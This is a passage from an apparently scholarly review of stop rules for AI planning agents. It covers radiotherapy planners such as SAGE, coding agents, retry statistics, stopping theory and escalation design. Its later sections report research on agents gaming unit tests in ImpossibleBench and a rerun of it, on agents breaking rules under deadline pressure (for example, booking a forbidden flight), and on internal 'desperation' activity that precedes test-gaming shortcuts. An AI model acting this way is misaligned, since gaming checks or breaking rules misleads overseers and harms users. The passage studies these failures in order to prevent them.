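Huang also measured the effect, using four recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands on each of 500 software bugs. The bugs came from real projects whose developers had fixed them, so solutions existed. One attempt solved 59.7%, two solved 66.1%, three 68.5% and four 70.0%. If every bug had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 97%. The second attempt solved about 16% of the remaining bugs, the third 7% and the fourth 5%, a steeper fall than in the Beta example. But each retry started afresh, with no information about what had gone wrong, and a planner that learns from its failures may do better.

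Failures can also share a cause outside the request. A script with no random element returns the same plan for the same inputs, so a second failure adds no information. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes coding agents that repeated a failed call at most twice, after waits of one and two seconds. Every run affected by a brief fault recovered, but all 101 runs that lost their sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs code) late in a task used up their retries. The three failures in each of those runs had the same cause, so they should count as one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) advises researchers to use data to estimate how dependent attempts are, instead of assuming they are independent.

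The logs of the clinical planner SAGE show how hard it can be to tell an infeasible request from a very hard one. In the 39 runs that Nusrat and Thind examined, 28 met every goal at the first dose calculation, five at the second, one at the third and one at the fourth, while four never did. A model with four infeasible requests and a constant success probability *p* of 0.78 per calculation for the rest fits well, predicting 27, 6, 1 and 0 successes at the first four calculations. But the four unsuccessful runs came from only two patients, and a model in which those two cases were feasible but very hard would fit just as well. A clinic would need far more than 39 runs to tell the two models apart.

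The formula should count only attempts that produced a new dose. Of the 94 numbered attempts in these logs, 11 did not, nine of them because the software failed to copy the plan. Such attempts take time but provide no evidence about the request.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose that an attempt takes 5 minutes and an escalation takes 60, and that a minute costs the same in both. One more attempt costs 5 minutes and saves 60 with probability *q*, so it pays while

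$$60q > 5, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

In the table, the planner whose requests all have the same *p* passes this test after five failures (9.8%) and fails it after six (4.3%), so it halts after six. The planner whose requests vary in *p* halts after five, when the request is only 24% likely to be infeasible. Whoever receives the case should therefore not assume from a halt that the request is infeasible.

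The second planner also halts far more often, because 21% of all requests reach its fifth failure, while only about 5% reach the first planner's sixth. If the budget is ten attempts, a quarter of the requests the second planner halts would have succeeded had it continued, so those are false halts. Halting is still the right decision on these figures, because the extra attempts would have taken 22 minutes on average and saved 15.

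The two planners respond very differently when the time needed for an attempt or an escalation changes. If an escalation takes four hours, the threshold for *q* drops to 1 in 48. The first planner then halts after seven failures instead of six, and the second after 17 instead of five. If attempts take 20 minutes, as they did for Maniscalco and colleagues, and an escalation again takes an hour, the threshold rises to one in three. The first planner then halts after three failures and the second after one. A limit of five attempts copied from another clinic may therefore be far too low or too high, particularly if requests vary in difficulty. The results also depend on the assumption about minutes, because unattended computing at night costs little and a physicist's hour costs more than an hour of computer time.

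Huang makes the same comparison in money. The average cost per solved bug rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four, but each additional solved bug cost $3.02 at the second attempt, $6.96 at the third and $10.14 at the fourth. The fourth attempt is therefore worthwhile only if a solved bug is worth more than $10.14, which is far above the average cost. The $10.14 figure is the least certain, since it depends on about 30 bugs that the agent solved in exactly one of its four runs.

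A fixed limit is harder to choose because checkers make mistakes. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* gives the chance that an attempt passes as *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the chance that the attempt is correct, *s* the chance that the checker accepts a correct result, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For an infeasible request, *p* is zero and any plan that passes is wrong. If *f* is 2%, the chance that a bad plan gets through is 6% with three attempts and 18% with ten.

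The other complication is that many tasks have several steps, each with its own limit. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses this kind of process. If each try at a step fails with probability *r* and the limit is *R* tries, a run gets through that step with probability 1 − *r*ᴿ. With *r* = 0.4 and a limit of three, a run gets through one step 94% of the time but finishes a task of 20 such steps only 27% of the time, even though every step is feasible. Raising the limit to six tries increases this to 92%. A software agent with a long task therefore needs a higher limit per step than a planner making a single plan.

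### The theory of when to stop computing

The comparison between 60*q* and 5 is a simple case of an older theory. Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, treated computation as an action with drawbacks and benefits like any other. The *expected value of computation* is the improvement that further computing should bring to the final decision, minus the loss from the delay. A program should stop when this value is no longer positive.

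Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, applied the idea to algorithms that anyone can interrupt for an answer, and whose answers improve with time. The simplest approach fixes the running time in advance. That works if progress is predictable, but in AI problem-solving it often is not. The alternative is to monitor the run. For this the program needs a table, compiled from past runs, of the probability Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*) that an answer of quality *q*ᵢ will have quality *q*ⱼ after a further time Δ*t*. If *U*(*q*, *t*) is the value of an answer of quality *q* at time *t*, the value of one more step is

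$$\sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,U(q_j,\,t+\Delta t)\;-\;U(q_i,\,t)$$

A rule that stops when this value is zero or less is called myopic, because it looks only one step ahead. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that it is still optimal if checking it takes negligible time and the value can never become positive again once it is zero or less. Diminishing returns and a steady or rising cost of time guarantee the second condition. Both planners in the table qualify, because every failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

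The myopic rule fails when progress is flat at first and substantial later, as Horvitz and John Breese found with an algorithm for probabilistic inference. A planner's progress could follow this pattern if it needs one attempt to learn how the patient's anatomy responds. Suppose its next attempt has a 5% chance of success and the one after that 40%. One more attempt takes 5 minutes and saves 3 on average, so a planner following the myopic rule escalates, which takes 60 minutes. Allowing both attempts takes 5 + 0.95 × (5 + 0.6 × 60), or about 44 minutes on average. Hansen and Zilberstein solve this with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible step so that the value of continuing at each step includes the best choices available later. The program does this calculation once, before any run, and afterwards only looks up the answer.

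All of this assumes that more computing never makes the answer worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which a language model revises its answer whenever a checker, which may be wrong, rejects it. Let *b* be the probability that the current answer is valid, α the chance that a repair fixes an invalid one, and β the chance that it spoils a valid one. Another repair helps only if

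$$(1-b)\,\alpha > b\,\beta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b < \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If repairs fix 30% of invalid answers and spoil 10% of valid ones, they do more harm than good once the answer is over 75% likely to be valid. Wu and colleagues' rule is to stop when repairs become more likely to harm than help. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, the rule raised the share of valid answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always making five repairs, and it made 0.72 repairs on average. A radiotherapy planner can avoid most of the risk of spoiling a valid plan by keeping its best plan so far, because the dose calculation shows which plan that is. The rule ends by submitting the current answer, so escalating to a human would still need a separate step.

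### Restarts and heavy-tailed run times

Some attempts fail through bad luck. Many search programs make random choices, and a bad one early on can trap the search for a long time in a part of the search space with no solution. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues showed that run times in such searches are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long runs are much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution. In these cases, restarting with new random choices can work better than waiting.

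Suppose the chance that a run lasts longer than *t* minutes is 1/√*t*, for *t* of at least 1. Half of all runs finish within 4 minutes, yet the average run time is infinite. A run that has already lasted 4 minutes has a 29% chance of finishing in the next 4, compared with 50% for a fresh run. A program that restarts every 4 minutes finishes in 6 minutes on average.

Choosing the best restart time requires knowing the distribution of run times. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed in 1993 that a single fixed cutoff is optimal if the distribution is fully known. They also gave a schedule of run lengths, beginning 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, whose expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible even if nothing is known about the distribution.

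When a planner restarts its search, a run that was cut off early is weak evidence about whether the request is feasible, so a stop rule must account for how long each attempt lasted. Restarting also only helps when the search was unlucky. It would not have fixed OpenGray's deficient plans, which came from badly chosen objectives, and longer optimisation did not fix them either. If a request is infeasible, no restart schedule will ever finish, so the planner also needs a limit on the whole series of attempts.

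### Rules that stop when progress stalls

A count of failures doesn't measure how close each attempt came to the goal. In one SAGE run, the share of the target receiving the prescribed 21 Gy rose from 22% to 61%, then 88%, then 97%, against a goal of 95%. A rule that halted after three failures would have stopped one attempt too early. A stall rule is based on this trend and halts planning after a set number of attempts in a row with no improvement, or with less than a set amount. The brachytherapy planner described earlier stops after three rounds without improvement.

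In *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, Hansen and Cohen (1992) base the decision to continue or abandon a task on the time left and the distance still to go. They use dynamic programming to determine which to do for every pair of values. A planner that is 4 Gy over a limit and gets about 1 Gy closer with each attempt should probably continue if it has six attempts left and give up if it has two. A pure stall rule would let it continue in both cases because it is still improving.

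Stall rules also halt too early when results fluctuate. If a planner learns nothing between attempts, each result is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the best of the first six is equally likely to be any of them. The best therefore has a 50% chance of being among the first three. In that case the next three bring no improvement and the rule stops the run, even though further attempts are as likely to do well as the earlier ones were. For such a planner, a stall is hardly more informative than the number of attempts.

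The rule works better for planners that learn. If results varied only by luck, the second would be better than the first in half of cases, and the third would be the best so far in a third of cases. In RadOncGym, Miao and colleagues found that the second full optimisation produced a new best plan in 77.1% of cases, and the third did so in about two-thirds. The agent was clearly learning from feedback, so a failure to improve would have been more informative than it would be for a planner that doesn't learn.

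The unsuccessful SAGE runs include an easy case and a hard one. For one patient, the volume of normal brain receiving too much dose barely changed and always stayed well above the limit, so few people would object to a halt. For the other patient, all ten attempts in the second run exceeded the 26.5 Gy limit on maximum dose to the target, with results between 26.9 and 28.1 Gy. The best result was only 0.4 Gy too high and the results varied by three times that amount, so one more attempt might plausibly have succeeded.

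Hansen and Zilberstein point out that nobody knows the best achievable result in advance. In their example of a salesman looking for the shortest tour of several cities, a tour of 260 is nearly perfect if the shortest possible is 250, but poor if it is 100. Similarly, a plan that stalls just above its limit may be the best the anatomy allows, or only the best this planner can find. A bound from a relaxed version of the problem, like the proofs in the previous section, would help distinguish the two cases.

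### Models that estimate their own chances

A planner could estimate its chance of success while an attempt is still running, instead of counting failures. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) developed this idea for a small language model that can hand a question to a larger one. As the small model writes its answer, a separate estimator updates the probability *B* that the finished answer will be correct. The estimator bases *B* on how uncertain the model is about each next word. Because a model can be confident and wrong, the estimator learns from labelled examples how reliable this signal is.

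Let *s* be the larger model's chance of being right, γ the cost of escalating, κ the cost of each further step and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. With *m* steps left, escalating is cheaper than finishing alone if

$$B < s - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{m\kappa}{L}$$

Shaikh first tested this in a simulation in which the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger model 90%. With the chosen costs, the threshold was 0.83 at the first step and 0.75 at the last. Since *B* starts at 0.60, the rule escalated 62% of questions after one step. The rule ignores the option of escalating later, when more evidence is in. A version that used dynamic programming to account for that option kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step, where it rose to 0.75. This version escalated 40% of questions instead of 68% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%.

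The simulation's assumptions favour the method. The larger model was equally good at easy and hard questions, which Shaikh acknowledges inflates the accuracy. When 30% of the wrong answers came with signals that looked like success, accuracy in a related test fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the model needed more help.

Shaikh's test on real models was narrower, using two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% and the large one alone 80.9%. The policy escalated whenever *B* fell below 0.5, which happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, while the total number of generated words and symbols stayed about the same as for the small model alone. But that total counts output from both models equally,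 although the larger one costs more to run. The experiment used one random seed and one fixed threshold, so the dynamic programming that did well in simulation remains untested on real models.

The estimates were only moderately good. Given one task the small model would solve and one it would fail, *B* ranked them correctly 76% of the time by the end of the answer, but only 51% at the start, barely above chance. Escalating early therefore saves work but relies on the weakest evidence. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the small model failed, so escalating to another model is no substitute for escalating to a person. A radiotherapy planner can measure the dose after each attempt, which is better evidence, so it would need such an estimator mainly to decide whether to start another attempt.

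RadOncGym let agents decide when to stop searching, and how often they did so varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol ended its own search in almost every case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 83.2% and Qwen3.6-27B in 64.7%. The remaining searches ran until the 16-turn limit. But all three models completed their three full optimisations in over 90% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol typically finished the third at turn 7 and stopped at turn 9, so it mostly stopped after using all three. Its plans were only slightly better, with 20.5% meeting every criterion, compared with 18.7% and 18.5% for the other two models.

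Miao and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed schedule, with less detailed feedback and no option to stop. The average improvement was 0.59 Gy, against 0.61 Gy when the agent chose for itself, and a case took 21 minutes instead of 27. The agents could consult a fast program that predicted the result of each optimisation, which is roughly what the theory of stopping requires. Its typical error on the plans the agents chose to test was 0.36 Gy, about five times the 0.07 Gy that the third optimisation added on average, so an agent could not have judged reliably whether the third optimisation was worth running.

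## What planners do when a constraint cannot be met

The agents in RadOncGym could end their own search, but many planners built on language models cannot. A planner without a way to stop may do something worse than stopping, such as spending its whole budget on a goal it keeps missing, submitting a plan that misses a core constraint, or breaking a rule so that the plan passes. Which of these it does depends largely on what its designers allow it to change.

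### SAGE and its ten attempts

Researchers at Henry Ford Health in Detroit built SAGE, the radiotherapy planning agent whose logs supplied several earlier examples. A language model running on the hospital's own computers sets the objective priorities in Eclipse, a commercial planning program. Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Local large language model-guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*, describe the version for prostate cancer. Each attempt has four steps:

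1. A program reads the dose figures from Eclipse and works out which goals pass.
2. The language model receives those results, the current priorities and a record of up to three earlier attempts.
3. It replies with new priorities, which are whole numbers from 1 to 200, and a reason for them.
4. Another program discards any invalid changes and sends the rest to Eclipse, which optimises the plan and calculates the dose.

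The model cannot move the beams, change the dose level of an objective or edit a clinical goal, so it cannot make a failing plan pass by loosening a limit. It can still waste attempts or finish with a deficient plan.

In tests on 17 prostate patients, SAGE always used all ten attempts, whatever the results. With the larger of the two language models tested, this took a median of 45 minutes. Some goals were still not met. The protocol allowed less than 1% of the bladder and of the rectum to receive 60 Gy, but plans from the most advanced version averaged 8.1% and 5.6%, and the clinic's own plans averaged 6.7% and 5.1%. The researchers accepted a missed goal if the physician-approved plan for the same patient also missed it. This test is reasonable in a study of past cases, but a planner cannot apply it to a new patient, who has no approved plan yet.

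The version for radiosurgery ends a run as soon as a plan passes every goal. If no plan has passed them all after ten attempts, the software selects the best one and a physicist reviews it. It has no rule for giving up sooner. When Nusrat and colleagues tested this version on 41 patients with brain tumours, every plan reached the required 95% coverage of the target. A keyword search of the model's written reasoning found 457 places where it checked a limit before changing anything and 735 where it corrected itself, but this reasoning could not end a run.

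### The logs of 39 runs

Nusrat and Thind audited 39 SAGE runs for 31 radiosurgery patients, whose treatments the hospital planned between July and September 2026. Each run had five goals. Four runs were unsuccessful, and the table lists the goal that each of them never met.

| Run | Failing goal | Required | Closest result | Last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 27, first | normal brain receiving 12 Gy or more | under 10 cm³ | 11.56 cm³ | 11.74 cm³ |
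| Patient 27, second | share of target receiving 21 Gy | over 95% | 82.35% | 81.59% |
| Patient 30, first | maximum dose to target | under 26.5 Gy | 27.49 Gy | 28.03 Gy |
| Patient 30, second | maximum dose to target | under 26.5 Gy | 26.90 Gy | 27.08 Gy |

None of the four runs ended on the result that came closest to meeting its goals. The runs covered two patients and used 38 of the 83 dose calculations in the logs. Stopping each run after four failed calculations would have avoided 22 of those 38 without cutting short any successful run, since the slowest successful run met its goals at the fourth calculation. But this threshold was chosen with hindsight, and another 39 runs might include one that succeeds at the sixth calculation.

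In all 88 of its replies, the language model identified exactly the goals that had failed in the figures it received. But its instructions included no action for stopping or requesting review, so it could respond to a failing goal only with another set of priorities. The logs record no manual intervention.

The instructions for Patient 30's second run included something like a stop rule. If the maximum dose to the target still failed after four attempts, the model was to write the flag "not feasible with priorities". The dose failed on all ten attempts, but the model never wrote the flag. No prompt gave the attempt number or showed more than the three most recent attempts, so no prompt contained four failures. At the seventh attempt, the model's reasoning mentioned the rule, counted the three attempts shown, and postponed the flag.

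The model did write a different flag, "no control", which the instructions required when no objective could influence a failing goal. It did so on the last attempt of Patient 27's first run, after the transfer fault described earlier had left only one objective in Eclipse. The model could check that condition from a single prompt. One case of each flag is little evidence, but both fit the explanation that the model followed the rule whenever it had the information to do so. The program around the model could easily supply the missing count.

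Even a correctly written flag would not have ended the run, because the software stopped only on success or after ten attempts. The flag's wording, "Not feasible with priorities", was appropriately limited, since it left open whether a person could meet the goal by other means, such as redrawing the helper structures that dosimetrists use to shape the dose around a target.

Nobody knows whether any plan could have met the goals in these four runs. Patient 27's first run gave the brain too much dose and the second gave the target too little, which could mean that the two goals conflict or that the search overcorrected. The audit therefore shows that SAGE continued to generate plans, but it does not show that the goals were unreachable. On premise 2, the audit documents wasted attempts and a missing message to the staff, but the logs do not record harm to either patient.

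*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested agents built on small language models and found that 31% of their failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. When the agents were told not to repeat failed actions, that share was 17 percentage points lower (95% interval −44 to +12). The paper concludes that such an instruction is not a remedy, but with only 24 tasks, the result is compatible with a large improvement as well as with none.

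### Requests that no honest program can satisfy

Coding agents usually have more freedom than SAGE, including the freedom to make a wrong answer pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they do this. The agents had to write or repair a program to match a written specification, and they could also read a set of unit tests, short checks that run the program and compare its output with an expected value.

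The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. Suppose a function *f* should return 4 when given 2. In the *one-off* version of a task, the test requires 5 instead. The *conflicting* version includes both the original and altered tests, so *f*(2) must equal both 4 and 5. Together, the two tests form a short infeasibility certificate. The researchers also discarded altered tasks from real software projects if either the known correct solution or the unchanged program passed.

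The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that obeys will fail every one of these tasks. Any pass is therefore a violation, or a missed failure in planning terms, and can be identified without judging what the agent was trying to do.

On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 49%, while GPT-4.1 passed very few. More capable models generally passed more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The kind of task mattered even more than the model. On 103 short programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

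The wording of the instructions strongly affected results on the short problems. When the prompt asked for a program that passed all the tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting versions. When the prompt instead told it to stop and explain any flawed test, it passed 1%. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the larger tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Hiding checks from a planner that uses their results to improve its plan would involve the same tradeoff.

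Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the violation rate on the larger conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models, so most of the violations occurred even with a single submission. The researchers suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed. But an agent with several submissions also has more chances to get a violation to work. On ordinary tasks, the same change raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%. Extra submissions therefore turned about 15% of failures into passes on ordinary tasks and 7% of failures into violations on conflicting ones, so the extra chances alone could account for the whole increase in violations.

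The effect of task difficulty also fits poorly with the idea that frustration drives violations. Agents violated the specification more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, although hard tasks should cause more failures. Zhong and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can find a way round the tests.

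The paper's most useful result for stop rules came from giving agents a way to end the run. The original instructions told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the loop required a fixed number of turns and sent each failed submission back with feedback. In the new version, an agent that found an error in the task could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting tasks, this cut GPT-5's violation rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, probably because agents sometimes stopped when the task had no error.

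These results support premise 2 for GPT-5 and o3, since many of the runs that ended in a violation would otherwise have ended in a request for help. They provide less evidence about planners whose conflicts are harder to spot. OpenGray's full agent could escalate at any time, but did so in only 5 of 20 attempts at requests with a conflict it could have found by counting shared voxels. In the other 15, it used all three optimisations and submitted a plan with the unmet goals listed.

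### A rerun on newer models

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the short programming problems from ImpossibleBench on three newer Claude models. The violation rates differed widely.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | All impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

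Neither the weakest nor the strongest model had the highest rate, so capability alone does not explain the differences. Comparing these rates with GPT-5's 54% does not show that models have improved, because the 54% came from larger tasks. On short problems with the strictest instructions, GPT-5 already had a low rate in 2025.

Ghosh then looked at whether violations followed a streak of failed tests. The analysis covered 360 runs on one-off tasks, including some in which the prompt mentioned monitoring, and 55 of the runs ended in a violation. Those 55 did not have longer streaks than the other 305, so the analysis gave no sign that failure pushes agents towards violations. Given one run of each kind, picking the one with the longer streak would identify the violation 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a second set of runs the figure was 63%, but it fell to 45% when Ghosh compared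 runs at the same stage.

Violations also came early. Half occurred by the agent's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 appeared in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any tests. The agents could read the tests, so they could have discovered the contradiction before any test failed.

That limits how far the finding applies to a radiotherapy planner, which may detect a conflict only by failing. The tasks were also short and allowed at most three submissions, so the data contain little about what happens after ten failures. The analysis was exploratory and covered one company's models. The 95% interval around the 52% figure runs from 41% to 62%, which is wide enough that it could hide a modest effect of failure.

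### Rules that stand in the way of a deadline

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied agents given a goal and a rule that obstructs it. They call it *agentic pressure* when an agent runs out of permitted options while the consequences of failure grow. This pressure may come from a short deadline, a tool that keeps failing, or a user who pleads.

In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang tested agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips within a budget and other limits. They lengthened the tasks to more than 50 steps without corrective feedback, and separately made the agents' tools return occasional errors. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents met, even though nobody urged them to hurry. Compliance fell more for explicit user requirements, such as the budget, than for common-sense ones, such as not visiting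 the same restaurant twice. However, the agents may have lost track of the requirements rather than given them up to finish the task.

The main experiment used 1,000 cases from TravelPlanner, two other agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios, each with a low-pressure and a high-pressure version. Some of the high-pressure cases were impossible, and the right response to those was to refuse and explain why. Jiang and Tang measured *safety adherence* as the share of applicable constraints that an agent satisfied at each step, averaged over the run, and measured *goal success* separately.

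| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |

Adherence fell for all five models. Jiang and Tang interpret this as agents trading safety for success, which fits GPT-4o and, more weakly, Llama-3-70B. The other three did worse on both adherence and success. The success figures include both goals reached by breaking a rule and justified refusals of impossible tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent stopped when it should have.

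Jiang and Tang also argue that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable. The adherence figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o lost 23% of its low-pressure adherence and the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 24%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 32%. The difference is clearer in the models' written reasoning. GPT-4o scored this reasoning from 0 to 5 for how far it argued that breaking a rule was justified. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6, and GPT-4o, scoring its own reasoning, averaged 4.6. Human raters agreed with 92.3% of the scores in a sample of 300, so the scoring seems fairly reliable. Under pressure, a small model may break a rule because it forgets it, while a larger one may do so after arguing for an exception.

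More prompting did not help GPT-4o. Its adherence fell by 0.166 with ordinary instructions, by 0.172 when the prompt repeated the constraints prominently, and by 0.180 when the model reviewed its own plan before acting. Jiang and Tang had more success with *pressure isolation*, in which one call to the model removes urgent language and condenses error messages, and a second call plans from the summary. This reduced the fall from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. Much of the fall remained, so either the summaries still conveyed some of the pressure or much of the problem lay in the tasks themselves.

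In one case, an urgently worded task required an agent to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and tried several alternatives. When it had confirmed that no permitted route would arrive in time, it decided to book a flight as an exception. Given the same task without the urgent language, it again found no permitted route, but refused. Failing to find a route was therefore not enough to make the agent break the rule in this example. The urgent language made the difference, though the failed searches may also have been necessary, since the agent had no reason to break the rule while a train might still have worked.

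All of this took place in simulations, with no real consequences for travellers. Jiang and Tang think real stakes would make the problem worse. That is plausible for agents that respond to urgent language, but real deployments have restrictions that a simulated booking system may lack. The models in the study are also no longer the most capable.

### Whether repeated failure causes violations

Ghosh's result and the Tokyo case suggest that failures alone explain few violations. Research on a language model's internal activity suggests otherwise. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. The researchers found each pattern by having the model write stories about characters with that emotion, then recording its activity as it processed the stories.

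The researchers then tracked the pattern for "desperate" during a coding task with a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. Its activity was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would satisfy the tests without solving the problem. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests. To find out whether the pattern influenced the outcome, the researchers artificially raised its activity in similar tasks, and the model violated the requirements more often. Raising the activity of the pattern for "calm" made violations less frequent.

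The researchers intervened on the model's internal activity, so this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between streaks of failures and violations would be. But they did not vary the number of failures. They only observed the link between failures and the activity as the model worked, and their artificial increase in the activity may be larger than anything a few failed tests would produce.

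*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method cannot distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situation that usually accompanies it. The pattern labelled "desperate", for example, might encode something like "the permitted options have run out". The objection makes little difference to a stop rule, because on either reading something in the model changes as failures accumulate and makes violations more likely. It matters more to anyone who hopes to prevent violations by making a model calmer, since that might leave the representation of the situation in place.

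A cleaner test would give the same agent the same impossible request after zero, three or nine failures, with the same number of submissions left. If violations rose with the number of earlier failures, extra chances to submit could not be the reason, as they could be in ImpossibleBench. The evidence so far suggests that earlier failures have little effect on violations when an agent can see the contradiction at once. They may matter more in long tasks where the agent discovers the conflict gradually and has a strong incentive to finish.

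Premise 2 does not depend on the answer, because GPT-5 and o3 committed far fewer violations when they could ask for help, whatever had caused the earlier ones. The answer matters more for when a stop rule must act. If violations built up with failures, a limit of three or four attempts would prevent many of them. But 16 of the violations that Ghosh recorded came before any failed test, so a rule that counts failures would have missed them all. Such a rule can also miss later violations, because a plan that passes by violating a constraint looks like a success and resets or ends the count. SAGE avoids this problem because a separate program decides which goals pass and the language model cannot change them. A coding agent that can influence its own checks needs another check that it cannot influence, or its stop rule may never be triggered.

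## The parts of a working stop rule

Besides a well-chosen limit, a working stop rule needs checks before the first attempt, a measured trigger, a reliable count of attempts, a stop action, a record of why the planner stopped, and a restart rule. Without these, the planner may start on an impossible request, treat a new failure as progress, miscount its attempts, or halt without recording why. Someone may also restart it without fixing anything.

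### Checks before the first attempt

A count of the voxels shared by the target and the lower jaw was enough to prove one OpenGray request infeasible. Without that check, a planner would use up its attempts and hand over a series of failures instead of a proof. Other early checks cover inputs, such as units and outlines, and can test the planner on a case with a known solution.

For software agents, a useful first check is whether the failure still exists. In *RELAY*, Nourry and Higo (2026) studied old versions of open-source programs that no longer build, often because something they download has changed or disappeared. Of the 2,451 cases their system attempted, 286 later built without any repair. In a controlled comparison of 49 cases that had built after a repair, 25 also built without it. An agent that doesn't first rerun the original build may use up its budget on a fault that no longer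 exists.

### A measured trigger

In RELAY, a language model writes general repair rules, such as one that redirects a dead download link to an archive, and ordinary software applies them to every matching case. After each repair, the system rebuilds the program and compares the new failure with the previous one. Two failures count as the same if they have the same type, phase and error text after the software removes details such as file paths and version numbers from the text.

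Two other designs use different triggers. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. The agent learns of each constraint only when its plan violates it. For example, an agent that plans to iron a suit might then learn that the house has no iron. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and proposes a list of stop rules for them.

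| Design | A run ends when | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nourry and Higo | the build succeeds; no rule applies; two attempts in a row end in the same failure; or the fix would exceed the permitted scope | the system records the reason, then passes an unsolved case to an agent or sets it aside |
| Liu and colleagues | the plan meets every constraint; the turns run out; or two turns in a row violate no new constraint | the benchmark scores the result |
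| Bilal and colleagues | a budget runs out; evidence is missing; a check fails; observations keep contradicting each other; the problem stays ambiguous; or the next step exceeds the agent's authority | the agent escalates or undoes its change, and hands over its record of tool calls |

RELAY treats a changed failure as progress. That makes sense for software builds, where fixing one error often exposes the next, but it can keep useless repairs going. For three repair strategies, 51 variants of the rules changed the failure 575 times without restoring any build. A radiotherapy planner with this trigger could alternate between too much dose to the spinal cord and too little to the target, failing differently each time without improving the plan. When constraints are numerical, the trigger should measure the size of the violation.

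The trigger can also fire too early. Removing version numbers from error messages can make two different failures look identical, so the rule might halt a repair that was making progress.

In AdaPlanBench, violating a hidden constraint counts as progress because the agent learns something from it. The benchmark ends a run when the agent violates only known constraints for two turns, since it is probably not using what it has learned. On average across ten models, 17.91% of runs ended this way. Some may be false halts, since the tasks have solutions and the agent might have recovered on the next turn.

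Part of the repetition came from the models losing track of the constraints. When Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints at every turn, the share of runs ending in a plan that met them typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But for three of the four models tested, the share that also passed the quality checks rose by less than 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 91% of runs, yet only 35% of its runs produced a plan that was also good enough to use. A rule that ends a run as soon as the plan meets every listed constraint can therefore accept a useless plan if the list omits the plan's purpose.

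### Budgets and counts outside the model

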